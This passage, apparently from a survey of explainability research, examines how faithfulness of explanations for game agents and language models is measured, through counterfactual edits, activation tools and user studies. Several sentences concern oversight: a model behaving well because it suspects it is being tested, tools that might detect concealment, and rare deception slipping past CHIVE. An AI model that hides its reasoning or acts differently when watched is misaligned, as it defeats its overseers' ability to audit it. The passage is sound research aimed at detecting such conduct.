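An edit can produce a state that the environment never could. For example, it might delete the river but leave the bridge, or place a farmer inside a wall. As with removal tests, it is hard to know what the agent's response to such a state means. Kim and colleagues list invalid edits among their sources of error. RACCER, the method tested on the dragon game, avoids them by using only states that the agent can reach within a few steps. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it excludes situations that take longer to arise, and some of those may reveal a wrong goal.

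Changing the situation is also harder when the agent has memory. If researchers remove a skeleton from the screen, the soldier's memory may still contain it. In a language-model agent, the state includes the history of the run, so changing one tool result can leave later messages that refer to the old one. Researchers then have to edit those messages too or restart the run from the changed step.

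A correct prediction of one action is also weak evidence about a long plan, because a single action can fit several plans, just as it can fit several goals. Ten of the Crafter scenarios are about the agent's plan, and FAX scored 0.48 on them, but the evaluator checks one action after each edit.

To test the plan, researchers can let the policy run for many steps from the original state s and from the edited state s′, repeat both runs, and measure

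Δ = P(event | s′) − P(event | s),

where the event is something the plan implies, such as crossing the bridge within 200 steps. Suppose the explanation is that the soldier crosses in order to escort farmers. Removing the farmers should then make crossings much rarer. If the soldier crosses in 90 percent of runs with farmers and 85 percent without them, the explanation is probably wrong, even if it predicted the first step correctly in every run. Such tests are cheap in a simulator but expensive for a robot or for an agent that sends real emails.

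### CHIVE: explaining behavior found in ordinary use

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, use changes in frequency to study single responses by language models. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behavior in ordinary conversations and looks for its cause. It works in four stages:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with users, 30 times each.
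2. A second model reads the answers, flags unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how the frequency of the behavior changes.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

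In one investigation, the model Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent changed only the parameter names, from max and min to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was evidently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

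Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to two true and two false claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false if by at most 15. For example, renaming the parameters changed the frequency by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true.

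They discard edits with effects between 15 and 50 points, which makes the labels less likely to be wrong by chance. When a behavior occurs about half the time, the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured change of 30 points could easily reflect a real change of 20 or 40. But the test then contains no moderate effects, which may be common in practice. Further filters keep only claims that have a concrete cause, change one thing at a time and remain true when another agent repeats the edit. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained. The main conclusions were the same without the filters.

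#### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether interpretability tools help an observer predict a model's behavior. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. They tested three such tools:

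- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

None of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the observer rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Across a range of settings for Gemma, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better as observers. Claude Fable 5 optimized the prompts and settings overnight, also without success. Similar tools had helped in auditing games, where investigators look for a quirk that researchers have trained into a model.

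The tools did influence the observer. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described a random integer between min and max, which helped the observer identify the misleading names. But other cases offset these successes, because the output missed the relevant information or pointed the wrong way. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated it for only 0.6 percent of the true claims. The observer therefore had to infer a cause from two things appearing together, much as readers of saliency maps do.

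#### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to judge such claims about their own answers. Both improved substantially on investigations they hadn't seen, including some based on conversations from an automated tool that probes models for bad behavior. They also got better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, though the training had not targeted hints. On the new investigations, both had an AUROC within 0.03 of the score for Opus 4.8, which only read the same conversations.

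This success doesn't require self-knowledge. When Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about themselves and about the other, each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanations, but they tested explanations in the models' own words rather than yes-or-no predictions after training. Both results suggest that privileged self-knowledge contributes little to these predictions.

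Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The large model's accuracy at recognizing when a hint had determined its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the small model did not improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

#### What the null result covers

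Anyone who can run the model can see the edit's effect by making it, so nobody needs a tool to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore present the test as a proxy for questions that no clean experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Most of the behaviors in their data are simpler, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. The researchers also don't know how accurately a perfect observer could predict the result without running the edit, and tools that examine a network's weights or circuits might do better than those that read activations.

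In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence". This seems right. Saying that a model broke a rule because it considered the rule illegitimate implies that it would have followed the rule had it considered it legitimate, and the tools did not help predict such counterfactuals. They may still detect that a model is representing something like concealment, which can be valuable in itself.

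CHIVE is also limited to behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of answers, because the effects of edits on rarer behavior are hard to measure with 30 samples. It would miss a model that deceives its user once in a hundred answers.

### Who chooses the changes

In studies by Chen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, a language model reads the explanation and writes changed situations to which the explanation should apply. This tests what the explanation claims but may miss what it leaves out. If an explanation of the soldier never mentions the weather, the language model is unlikely to write a situation in which it rains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their models probably don't cover all the relevant changes, and suggest that users and developers decide which ones matter to them.

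Changes written by a model can also test the wrong thing. Mayne and colleagues cite a case from the earlier study in which a model explains why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't cover.

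Mayne and colleagues avoid this by taking changed cases from existing data. These cases are realistic and don't depend on the explanation, but they preserve the correlations in the data. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height, so two recorded states would hardly ever differ in the height of only one of them. The false explanation that the agent follows the ball would therefore pass nearly every test. Exposing it required a change that does not occur in ordinary play, such as hiding the opponent.

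*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also takes its changes from existing data, but the changes are much larger. Each of its 1,204 pairs consists of two questions about the same Wikipedia passage. The model's step-by-step reasoning about the first question raised an observer's accuracy on the second by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points. But Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points when the observer was predicting two other models, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama 3. The reasoning probably helped largely by pointing out what the passage does and doesn't contain.

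A third approach is to change questions by fixed linguistic rules. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) bases its rules on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which describe what speakers expect of one another. The rules replace a key term with a related one, swap words like "some" and "all", add relevant facts, or deny something that the question assumes. Hong and Roth compared the resulting questions with ones written by three language models. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to the changed questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

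| Type of change | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption denied | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "Some" and "all" swapped | 82% | 84% |

Accuracy depended far more on the type of change than on the explanation. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36 to 82 percent across types of change, while explanations never added more than 6 points. Small changes were easy partly because people could assume GPT-4 would repeat its answer. A study that used only model-written questions would have concluded that the explanations were useless, while one that used only added facts would have found a modest benefit.

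### Human and model judges

Most of these studies use language models as observers, and the evidence that models can replace people is mixed. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On factual questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between people. On the choice between two replies, it was 0.30 between GPT-4 and people and 0.27 between people. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement on the second task was low in both cases. Limpijankit and colleagues found a kappa of 0.61 between model and human and 0.54 between humans for news. For medical advice, the figures were 0.65 and 0.74.

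These judges only had to decide what an explanation implied or whether a text contained a particular point. Hong and Roth instead asked judges to guess the model's answer. The language model judge's yes-or-no guesses matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The size of the benefit also depends on the observer. In the same study, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one predicted better without them. People improved by only 2 points, from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which is an NSG of about 5 percent. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

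## Why the measures disagree

Agreement, removal tests, simulation gain and counterfactual prediction can score the same explanation very differently, even when every measurement is exact. The reasons are easiest to see in an example small enough to calculate by hand.

### One agent, three explanations

A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 5 and steps left or right. In training, a coin worth one point always lies in cell 10, and the agent always walks right. In the test, the coin lies in cell 0 or cell 10 with equal chance, and the agent still walks right. Each run lasts five steps, just enough to reach either end. The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, the game in which Langosco and colleagues trained the agent that ran past the coin.

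One explanation is that the agent walks to the coin. Another is that it walks right. A third only lists every training state with the action the agent took there. The table assumes that observers believe the explanation, and that a copy following the list stands still in any state not on it.

| Measure | "Walks to the coin" | "Walks right" | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, training states | 100% | 100% | 100% |
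| Agreement, test states | 50% | 100% | 100% of the half it covers |
| Return in the test, relative to the agent's | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| Comprehensiveness, training states (high is good) | 0 | 0 | none |
| Sufficiency, training states (low is good) | 0 | 0 | none |
| Infidelity, training states (low is good) | 1 | 0 | none |
| Simulation gain in the test, observer who expects it to seek the coin | 0 | +50 points | 0 |
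| Simulation gain in the test, observer who expects it to keep walking right | −50 points | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual precision, coin moved from 10 to 0 | 0% | 100% | undefined |

Agreement on the training states can't distinguish the three explanations. In the test, "walks to the coin" is wrong in every state where the coin is at 0 and right in the others, so if the coin were there in only 2 percent of runs, this false explanation would still score 98 percent. The list scores 50 percent if researchers count the states it doesn't cover as errors, 75 percent if they let the reader guess, and 100 percent if they leave those states out.

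Removal tests require turning each explanation into a set of marked features. "Walks to the coin" marks the coin, with an influence of 1, and "walks right" marks nothing. Deleting the coin doesn't change the agent's behavior, so "walks to the coin" gets a comprehensiveness of 0, which is a bad score. This casts doubt on the false explanation using training states alone, which agreement could not do. But "walks right" gets the same bad score, because no deletion can affect an agent that ignores its surroundings. Sufficiency is perfect for both, since the agent also walks right when it sees only the coin or nothing. Infidelity separates them, because "walks to the coin" predicts a drop of 1 when the coin disappears and the actual drop is 0. The list marks no features, so none of these tests applies to it.

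No explanation can produce a simulation gain on training steps, because anyone who has watched a few training runs can already predict every one. The normalized gain, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement, is then 0/0 and therefore undefined. It is also unstable when there is little room for improvement. If an observer gets 99 of 100 predictions right without an explanation, getting one more right with it gives a normalized gain of 100 percent, and getting one fewer right gives −100 percent. Researchers should also report the plain gain and choose states that people can't already predict.

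Even a perfect score for "walks right" would not rule out "walks to the right-hand wall", which would match the agent's behavior equally well in training and in the test. Langosco and colleagues faced this ambiguity in CoinRun, where the coin always lay next to a wall in training. Their further experiments favored "move right".

### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues give a general account of how such measures differ. Let s(x) be the score that a model gives to its chosen output on input x, and let e be an explanation of that output. A measure of faithfulness then has the form

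Faith(e; x, s) = A_{ω∼ν}[ ℓ(ω; s) ],

which they call the faithfulness functional. It has three parts. The distribution ν determines which comparisons ω to make, each with a changed input x′. The assessment rule ℓ determines how far the model's response to x′ counts in favor of the explanation. The aggregation rule A combines the assessments into one number. In the table below, higher values are always better, so sufficiency and infidelity have their signs reversed.

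| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Delete the marked features | s(x) − s(x′) | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the marked features | s(x′) − s(x) | Mean |
| Infidelity | Change features at random | −(actual drop − predicted drop)² | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features, all of one size | Actual drop, paired with the total influence the explanation gives the set | Correlation |

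Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this way, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Their account covers only explanations that mark or score the features behind a single output, but the same three choices also describe action fidelity. Its comparisons are states drawn from a distribution, its assessment is whether the two actions match, and its aggregation is the mean. In the corridor, only the comparisons changed between training and test, and this halved the score of "walks to the coin".

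### How rankings reverse

Two measures are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove that every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness is rank-non-equivalent.

Their proof uses a model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Deleting a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, for features 1 to 4 respectively. Keeping only two features gives these scores:

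- features 1 and 2: 1
- features 3 and 4: 6
- features 2 and 3: 7
- features 1 and 4: 5

Three explanations, here called I, S and C, each assign every feature an influence score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the two highest-scoring features, while infidelity deletes one feature at a time.

| Explanation | Influence of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
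|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| S | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

For explanation S, keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Deleting them leaves features 1 and 4, with a score of 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. The drops S predicts differ from the actual drops by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so the mean squared error is 25.5.

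Infidelity ranks I first, sufficiency ranks S first, and comprehensiveness ranks C first. Dividing all the scores and influences by 20 turns the model's scores into probabilities without changing these rankings.

The reversals arise because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. The model loses almost no points if either one is deleted, but it loses 19 of its 20 points if both are. Infidelity doesn't detect this because here it deletes only one feature at a time. If it deleted features 3 and 4 together, explanation C would have the lowest error of the three.

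The proof shows that reversals can happen but doesn't show that they are common. There is some evidence that disagreement matters in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness metrics to choose which of a language model's self-explanations to include as worked examples in its prompts. The metrics often disagreed, and the choice of metric affected both which examples the model received and how much they helped.

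### What an agent adds

Researchers who study an agent also have to decide whose states to use, how far ahead to look, how to weight the states, and who the observer is.

The corridor agent's own runs never include cells 0 to 4. Suppose someone explains that the agent walks to the nearer end and goes right from the middle. This explanation matches every step of every run, in training and in the test. But if researchers start the agent once in each of cells 1 to 9 and check its first step, the explanation is right in only five of the nine cells. In the Crafter benchmark, the test states depend on the explanation, so Kim and colleagues advise reading the faithfulness score together with a rating of how informative the explanation is.

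A five-step horizon is too short to show whether the agent would turn around at the right-hand end and go back for the coin. If it did, a 15-step run with the coin at 0 would have five steps to the right and ten to the left. "Walks right" would then match only a third of the steps, and the agent might be searching for the coin after all. Gyevnar and Towers suggest having people predict the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge, as a compromise between predicting its next action and identifying its overall goal. But they know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers might have to label states by hand.

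Weighting states by how much a single action affects the reward, as VIPER does when it trains decision trees, would completely hide the failure in the corridor. With the coin at 10, a single step to the left makes the agent miss the coin, because it has no steps to spare. With the coin at 0, a single step makes no difference to an agent that otherwise walks right, because it gets nothing either way. The states with the coin at 0 therefore get zero weight, and "walks to the coin" scores 100 percent.

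Weighting states by how often they occur can also understate the importance of rare ones. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin elsewhere. States from so few levels would barely affect a frequency-weighted fidelity score.

The explanation "walks right" can add 50 points to an observer's prediction accuracy or nothing, depending on what the observer already expects. An observer who has seen one test run with the coin at 0 may also know what the agent will do without the explanation. A simulation gain therefore means little unless researchers report what the observer had seen beforehand.

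### Is it measurement error?

If two measures of the same property disagree, at least one is wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked removal tests for this kind of unreliability, with methods psychologists use to assess the consistency of their own tests. They trained one image classifier, explained its decisions with four kinds of saliency map, and scored the maps. As a control, they added a map that traced the edges in each picture without using the network.

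A reliable score should rank the kinds of map in a similar order across images. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Two removal tests that should both reward good maps had correlations of only 0 to 0.34 with each other across images.

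Changing the order of removal reversed the ranking of the methods. When Tomsett and colleagues altered the least important pixels first, the edge tracing was one of the two best maps, although it contained no information about the network. They suggest that edge-like maps give low importance to large areas of a single color, and that replacing these areas with the average color removes little information.

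Inconsistent rankings could also mean that the best kind of map really depends on the image. Tomsett and colleagues present their results only as an illustration of what can go wrong, because they tested one model on one dataset.

A consistent score can still be wrong, so other researchers test metrics on pairs of explanations where they already know which one is more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful explanation in such a pair higher.

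*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) created such pairs by changing the facts that language models rely on, mostly by putting false facts in the prompt. For example, one model is told that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer that she is not a singer, but an explanation that mentions research is faithful to only the first.

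One study tested seven metrics on two models and four tasks. No metric's diagnosticity was above 0.50, the score expected from guessing, on every task with both models. One metric replaces a model's written reasoning with dots and measures the effect on its answer. On fact-checking questions, that metric's diagnosticity was 0.82 for one model and 0.28 for the other.

Simulation gain never scored above 0.08, but most pairs probably tied, since the gain on a single question can only be −1, 0 or 1. A tie counts as a failure, so the low scores don't mean that the false explanation had the higher gain in the other cases. The answer key is also uncertain in places. On one of the four tasks, a check suggested that the changes to the models' facts had often not taken effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that labels from such studies hold only for the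 particular task and intervention.

Measurement error can't explain why sufficiency and infidelity disagree in the corridor, because every score there can be calculated exactly. Using too few test runs could still add error. In four runs, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the coin is at 10 every time, and "walks to the coin" would then score 100 percent. More runs would make this less likely.

### Is the concept incomplete?

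Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement comes from an incomplete definition. An explanation should be accurate, but marking a set of features doesn't specify what is being claimed about them. The claim could be that the decision depends on those features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those features are enough for the decision, which sufficiency tests. Either claim about the model's behavior can be true while the other is false.

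*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the written reasoning of language models. Young used three automatic methods to check whether the reasoning acknowledged a planted hint in 10,276 cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. A search for key phrases found an acknowledgment in 74.4 percent of cases. Adding a panel of language models to check the remaining cases raised this to 82.6 percent, while a separate language model judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7 percent. One model ranked first of twelve with the panel and seventh with the judge.

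In a typical disputed case, the reasoning mentions that a professor suggested answer B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The phrase search counts the mention as an acknowledgment, but the judge doesn't, because the reasoning never gives the suggestion as a reason for the answer. For hints of this kind, the panel method alone found an acknowledgment in 883 cases and the judge alone in only 2. Young takes this as evidence that the methods measure different things. Random errors would have produced disagreements in both directions, but a judge that was too strict would also produce this one-sided pattern, and the study had no human labels to check against.

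On the incomplete-definition view, the purpose of an explanation should determine the measure. Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to loan refusals. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo divides the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors, and an applicant looking for errors would want to know that. Shanklin and colleagues find reasons on both sides and leave the question open, so even a clear purpose may not settle every choice.

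Their argument is also limited to measures that depend on the model's scores, so it is unsurprising that all eight share a behavioral standard. It doesn't cover the dispute over whether explanations should be faithful to behavior or to the internal process, where people may really hold different concepts of faithfulness.

This view fits the corridor best. "Walks to the coin" accurately describes where the agent goes in training, but not what it would do if the coin moved. Someone who wants to know the agent's goal needs to know the latter, so the explanation clearly fails for that purpose. But knowing the purpose doesn't tell researchers which feature to change. The choice is easy in a corridor with one coin, but in Pong nobody thought of hiding the opponent until a readable copy of the agent led them to suspect that the agent relied on it.

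### Should researchers give up on a single score?

If the metrics all measured the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests this with three small language models. The researchers trained each model on reasoning that one metric had rated most faithful, then measured how its scores on other metrics changed.

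Four of the metrics alter the written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and measure the effect on the answer. Training a model on one of these improved its score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Another metric erases the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Training on that metric improved scores on the text-based ones in 24 of 30 and 23 of 25 comparisons. The metrics evidently have something in common, but improving on one does not guarantee improving on another.

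*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends less work on a universal score and more on what each metric measures and where it fails. Tomsett and colleagues advise using several metrics, and Young suggests reporting the range of results.

In the corridor, reporting a range would help little, because the scores for "walks to the coin" run from the worst possible to the best possible. An average would be worse, since it would depend on the choice of measures. Reporting agreement separately for runs with the coin at 10 (100 percent) and at 0 (0 percent) would be more useful. But if every measure used training states, even a long list of scores could leave out the most important fact, which is where the agent goes when the coin is somewhere else.

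## Recognizing a wrong goal or a hidden defect: experiments with people

The most direct way to test whether an explanation reveals an agent's goal is to show people the explanation and ask them what the goal is. Some researchers have done this, and others have asked people to find a defect or the cause of a failure. These tests are closer to what a safety researcher needs than predicting the agent's next action is, and the results are mixed.

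### Choosing the goal from a list

For their test of goal identification, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- Eat dots: one point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: one point for each pill, and one for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
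- Survive: half a point for every time step without losing a life.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for every time step alive.

The last reward encourages an agent to get itself killed as fast as possible. Towers and colleagues included it to see whether people notice a goal that makes no sense to a human player.

One hundred people recruited online each answered 16 questions. Each question showed a moment from one agent's game with an explanation, and the participant chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. One of the four kinds of explanation was a video clip of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another was a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two covered only the next action. One was a sentence that stated the action, and the other was a saliency map of what influenced it.

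Each kind of explanation received 400 answers. The "confident" columns below combine "confident" and "very confident" answers, and the last column shows the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped people understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video clip | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
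| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

By guessing, participants would get 25 percent of the questions right on average, and about 5 of the 100 would get at least three of their four questions right. With the video clips, 44 did, compared with between 5 and 9 with the other explanations.

People often failed to recognize the goal of the agent that tried to get itself killed. With the video clips, 45 of 100 answers about it were right, while 28 named energy pills and ghosts and 21 named survival. An agent that runs at ghosts in order to die may look a lot like one that hunts them. With saliency maps, the most common answer for this agent was that it wanted to eat dots. The most common answer was wrong for the other three goals too, so the maps led people to specific but false conclusions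 about what the agents were doing.

Accuracy with the reward forecasts was higher on this goal, at 50.5 percent, because it was the only goal with negative rewards and people could identify it just by seeing a minus sign. A bonus for dying would encourage much the same behavior without negative numbers. For the other three goals, accuracy with the forecasts was close to chance.

Sentences about the next action also appeared to help participants identify one goal, survival, for which 46.5 percent of answers were right. But participants who saw these sentences chose survival 144 times out of 400, so they would have been right about 36 percent of the time even if they had ignored the explanation. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die.

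Participants' confidence helped predict whether they were right only when they saw the video clips. With the clips, they were right 57 percent of the time when confident and 46 percent otherwise. For the other three explanations combined, 29 percent of confident answers were right, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy, since participants rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the clips but were right about half as often with the sentences.

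The study had no group without explanations. This matters most for the clips, because a clip is a sample of the agent's play. People might have done just as well with any few seconds of video, in which case the result would show the value of watching the agent rather than explaining it.

### The ship that never moves

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues asked people to find a defect in an agent. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of aliens and shelters behind barriers. For one agent, they masked the part of the screen that contains the ship, so the agent never saw its own position. With enough training, it scored almost as well on average as the normal agent. They had tried other defects, but some were too easy to notice.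 For example, an agent that couldn't see bullets hid under the barriers for most of the game.

The explanations were counterfactual states, which a generative network made by redrawing the current screen with as few changes as possible. A third image highlighted the differences between the original and redrawn screens. For comparison, half the participants saw real screens instead of generated ones. For each situation, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent had taken a different action, then chose the frame most similar to the current one by the agent's own internal representation.

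Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning took part, 30 in each group. The study had four main steps:

1. Participants played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent playing a full game.
2. They said which agent had a malfunction, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.
3. They studied ten explained screens from each agent and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to.
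4. They saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the questions from step 2 again.

| Group and time | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell | Named the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn screens, before | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Redrawn screens, after | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Real screens, before | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Real screens, after | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The redrawn screens helped a great deal. In those made for the flawed agent, the aliens and other objects changed but the ship never moved, because its position made no difference to an agent that couldn't see it. The real screens did not help people pick the right agent, and the decline from 19 to 14 is not statistically significant. One passage of the paper reports a significant improvement in both groups, but the second group's count fell. The second group also serves as a control because it went through the same steps, including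 the chart, so practice alone can't explain the first group's improvement.

Before receiving the explanations, none of the 60 participants named the defect. If they had guessed both the agent and the object at random, seven or eight would have been right. They probably assumed that an agent that dodges and shoots well must be able to see its ship. People make the same kind of mistake when they predict an agent's next action by assuming that it plays sensibly.

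The participants had a lot of help. The researchers told them that one of the two agents had a malfunction in its sensors, and gave them a list of four possible defects and a normal agent for comparison. Nobody saw two normal agents, so the study didn't measure how often people would report a defect that wasn't there. The researchers also adjusted a setting of the generative network for the flawed agent so that the changes in its redrawn screens would be visible. An investigator would have to choose such settings without knowing which agent is flawed.

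All 60 participants said that the explanations were useful, including those in the group whose accuracy fell.

### Useful but mostly false

Anyone can check whether an agent would take the stated action in the situation a redrawn screen shows. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) did this by giving redrawn screens to the two Space Invaders agents. The normal agent took the stated action in 18 percent of cases and the flawed agent in 17 percent. The test required repeating each image four times, because the agents normally receive four successive frames, and this repetition may have lowered the figures. But with screens from the paper's own, newer method, the figures in the same test were 70 percent for the normal agent and 53 percent for the flawed one.

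More than four out of five of these explanations were false by the standard of counterfactual prediction, yet 27 of 30 people used them to find the flawed agent. The real screens were true, because the agent had taken the stated action in each, but they confused people. Many differed from the original screen in a dozen irrelevant ways, and in some the ship had moved.

The redrawn screens correctly showed that the ship's position had no influence, which was the fact that mattered here. Huber and colleagues think the older method is good at leaving irrelevant objects alone but bad at finding a change that alters the action. Leaving irrelevant objects alone is enough to expose an agent's blindness to an object, but would not be enough to expose a defect in how the agent responds to an object it can see.

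Huber and colleagues therefore gave people a harder task. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One was rewarded with the game's standard score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another got points only for energy pills, and the third got a point for every step it survived. For each agent, participants saw five important moments and the action the agent took in each, then chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point only if they chose the object that the reward made central and no other object. Choosing Pac-Man as well did not affect the score.

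People who saw only the original moments averaged 0.8 out of 3 points. The average was 1.18 for those who also saw screens redrawn by the older method and 1.65 for those who saw screens from the new method. The difference between 0.8 and 1.65 is statistically significant, but exclusions may account for some of it. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and removed anyone who never looked at the counterfactual screens, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually fast. They removed seven people from the group with the new method and none from the group without counterfactuals, where the rule about looking at those screens could not apply.

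The extra understanding didn't help people choose between agents. When participants had to pick an agent to play for them, either to score points or to survive, the three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. The agent trained to survive lasted about nine times as long as the ghost hunter but scored less than half as many points, although people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

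People who saw no counterfactuals were also more satisfied than those who saw the older method's screens, although they scored lower.

### Finding the cause of a failure

In two other studies, participants knew that the agent had failed and had to find out why. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) explained car crashes in a highway driving simulator. The method searches the last few actions before a crash for a small set of changes that would have prevented it, such as slowing down two steps earlier. It favors changes that would also have worked if the other cars had behaved somewhat differently.

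Sixty people each studied ten crashes with explanations. Half received full explanations, and the other half received explanations that named the action to change but not what the car should have done instead. Everyone then saw nine new crashes without explanations and said which action the car should have changed, and to what.

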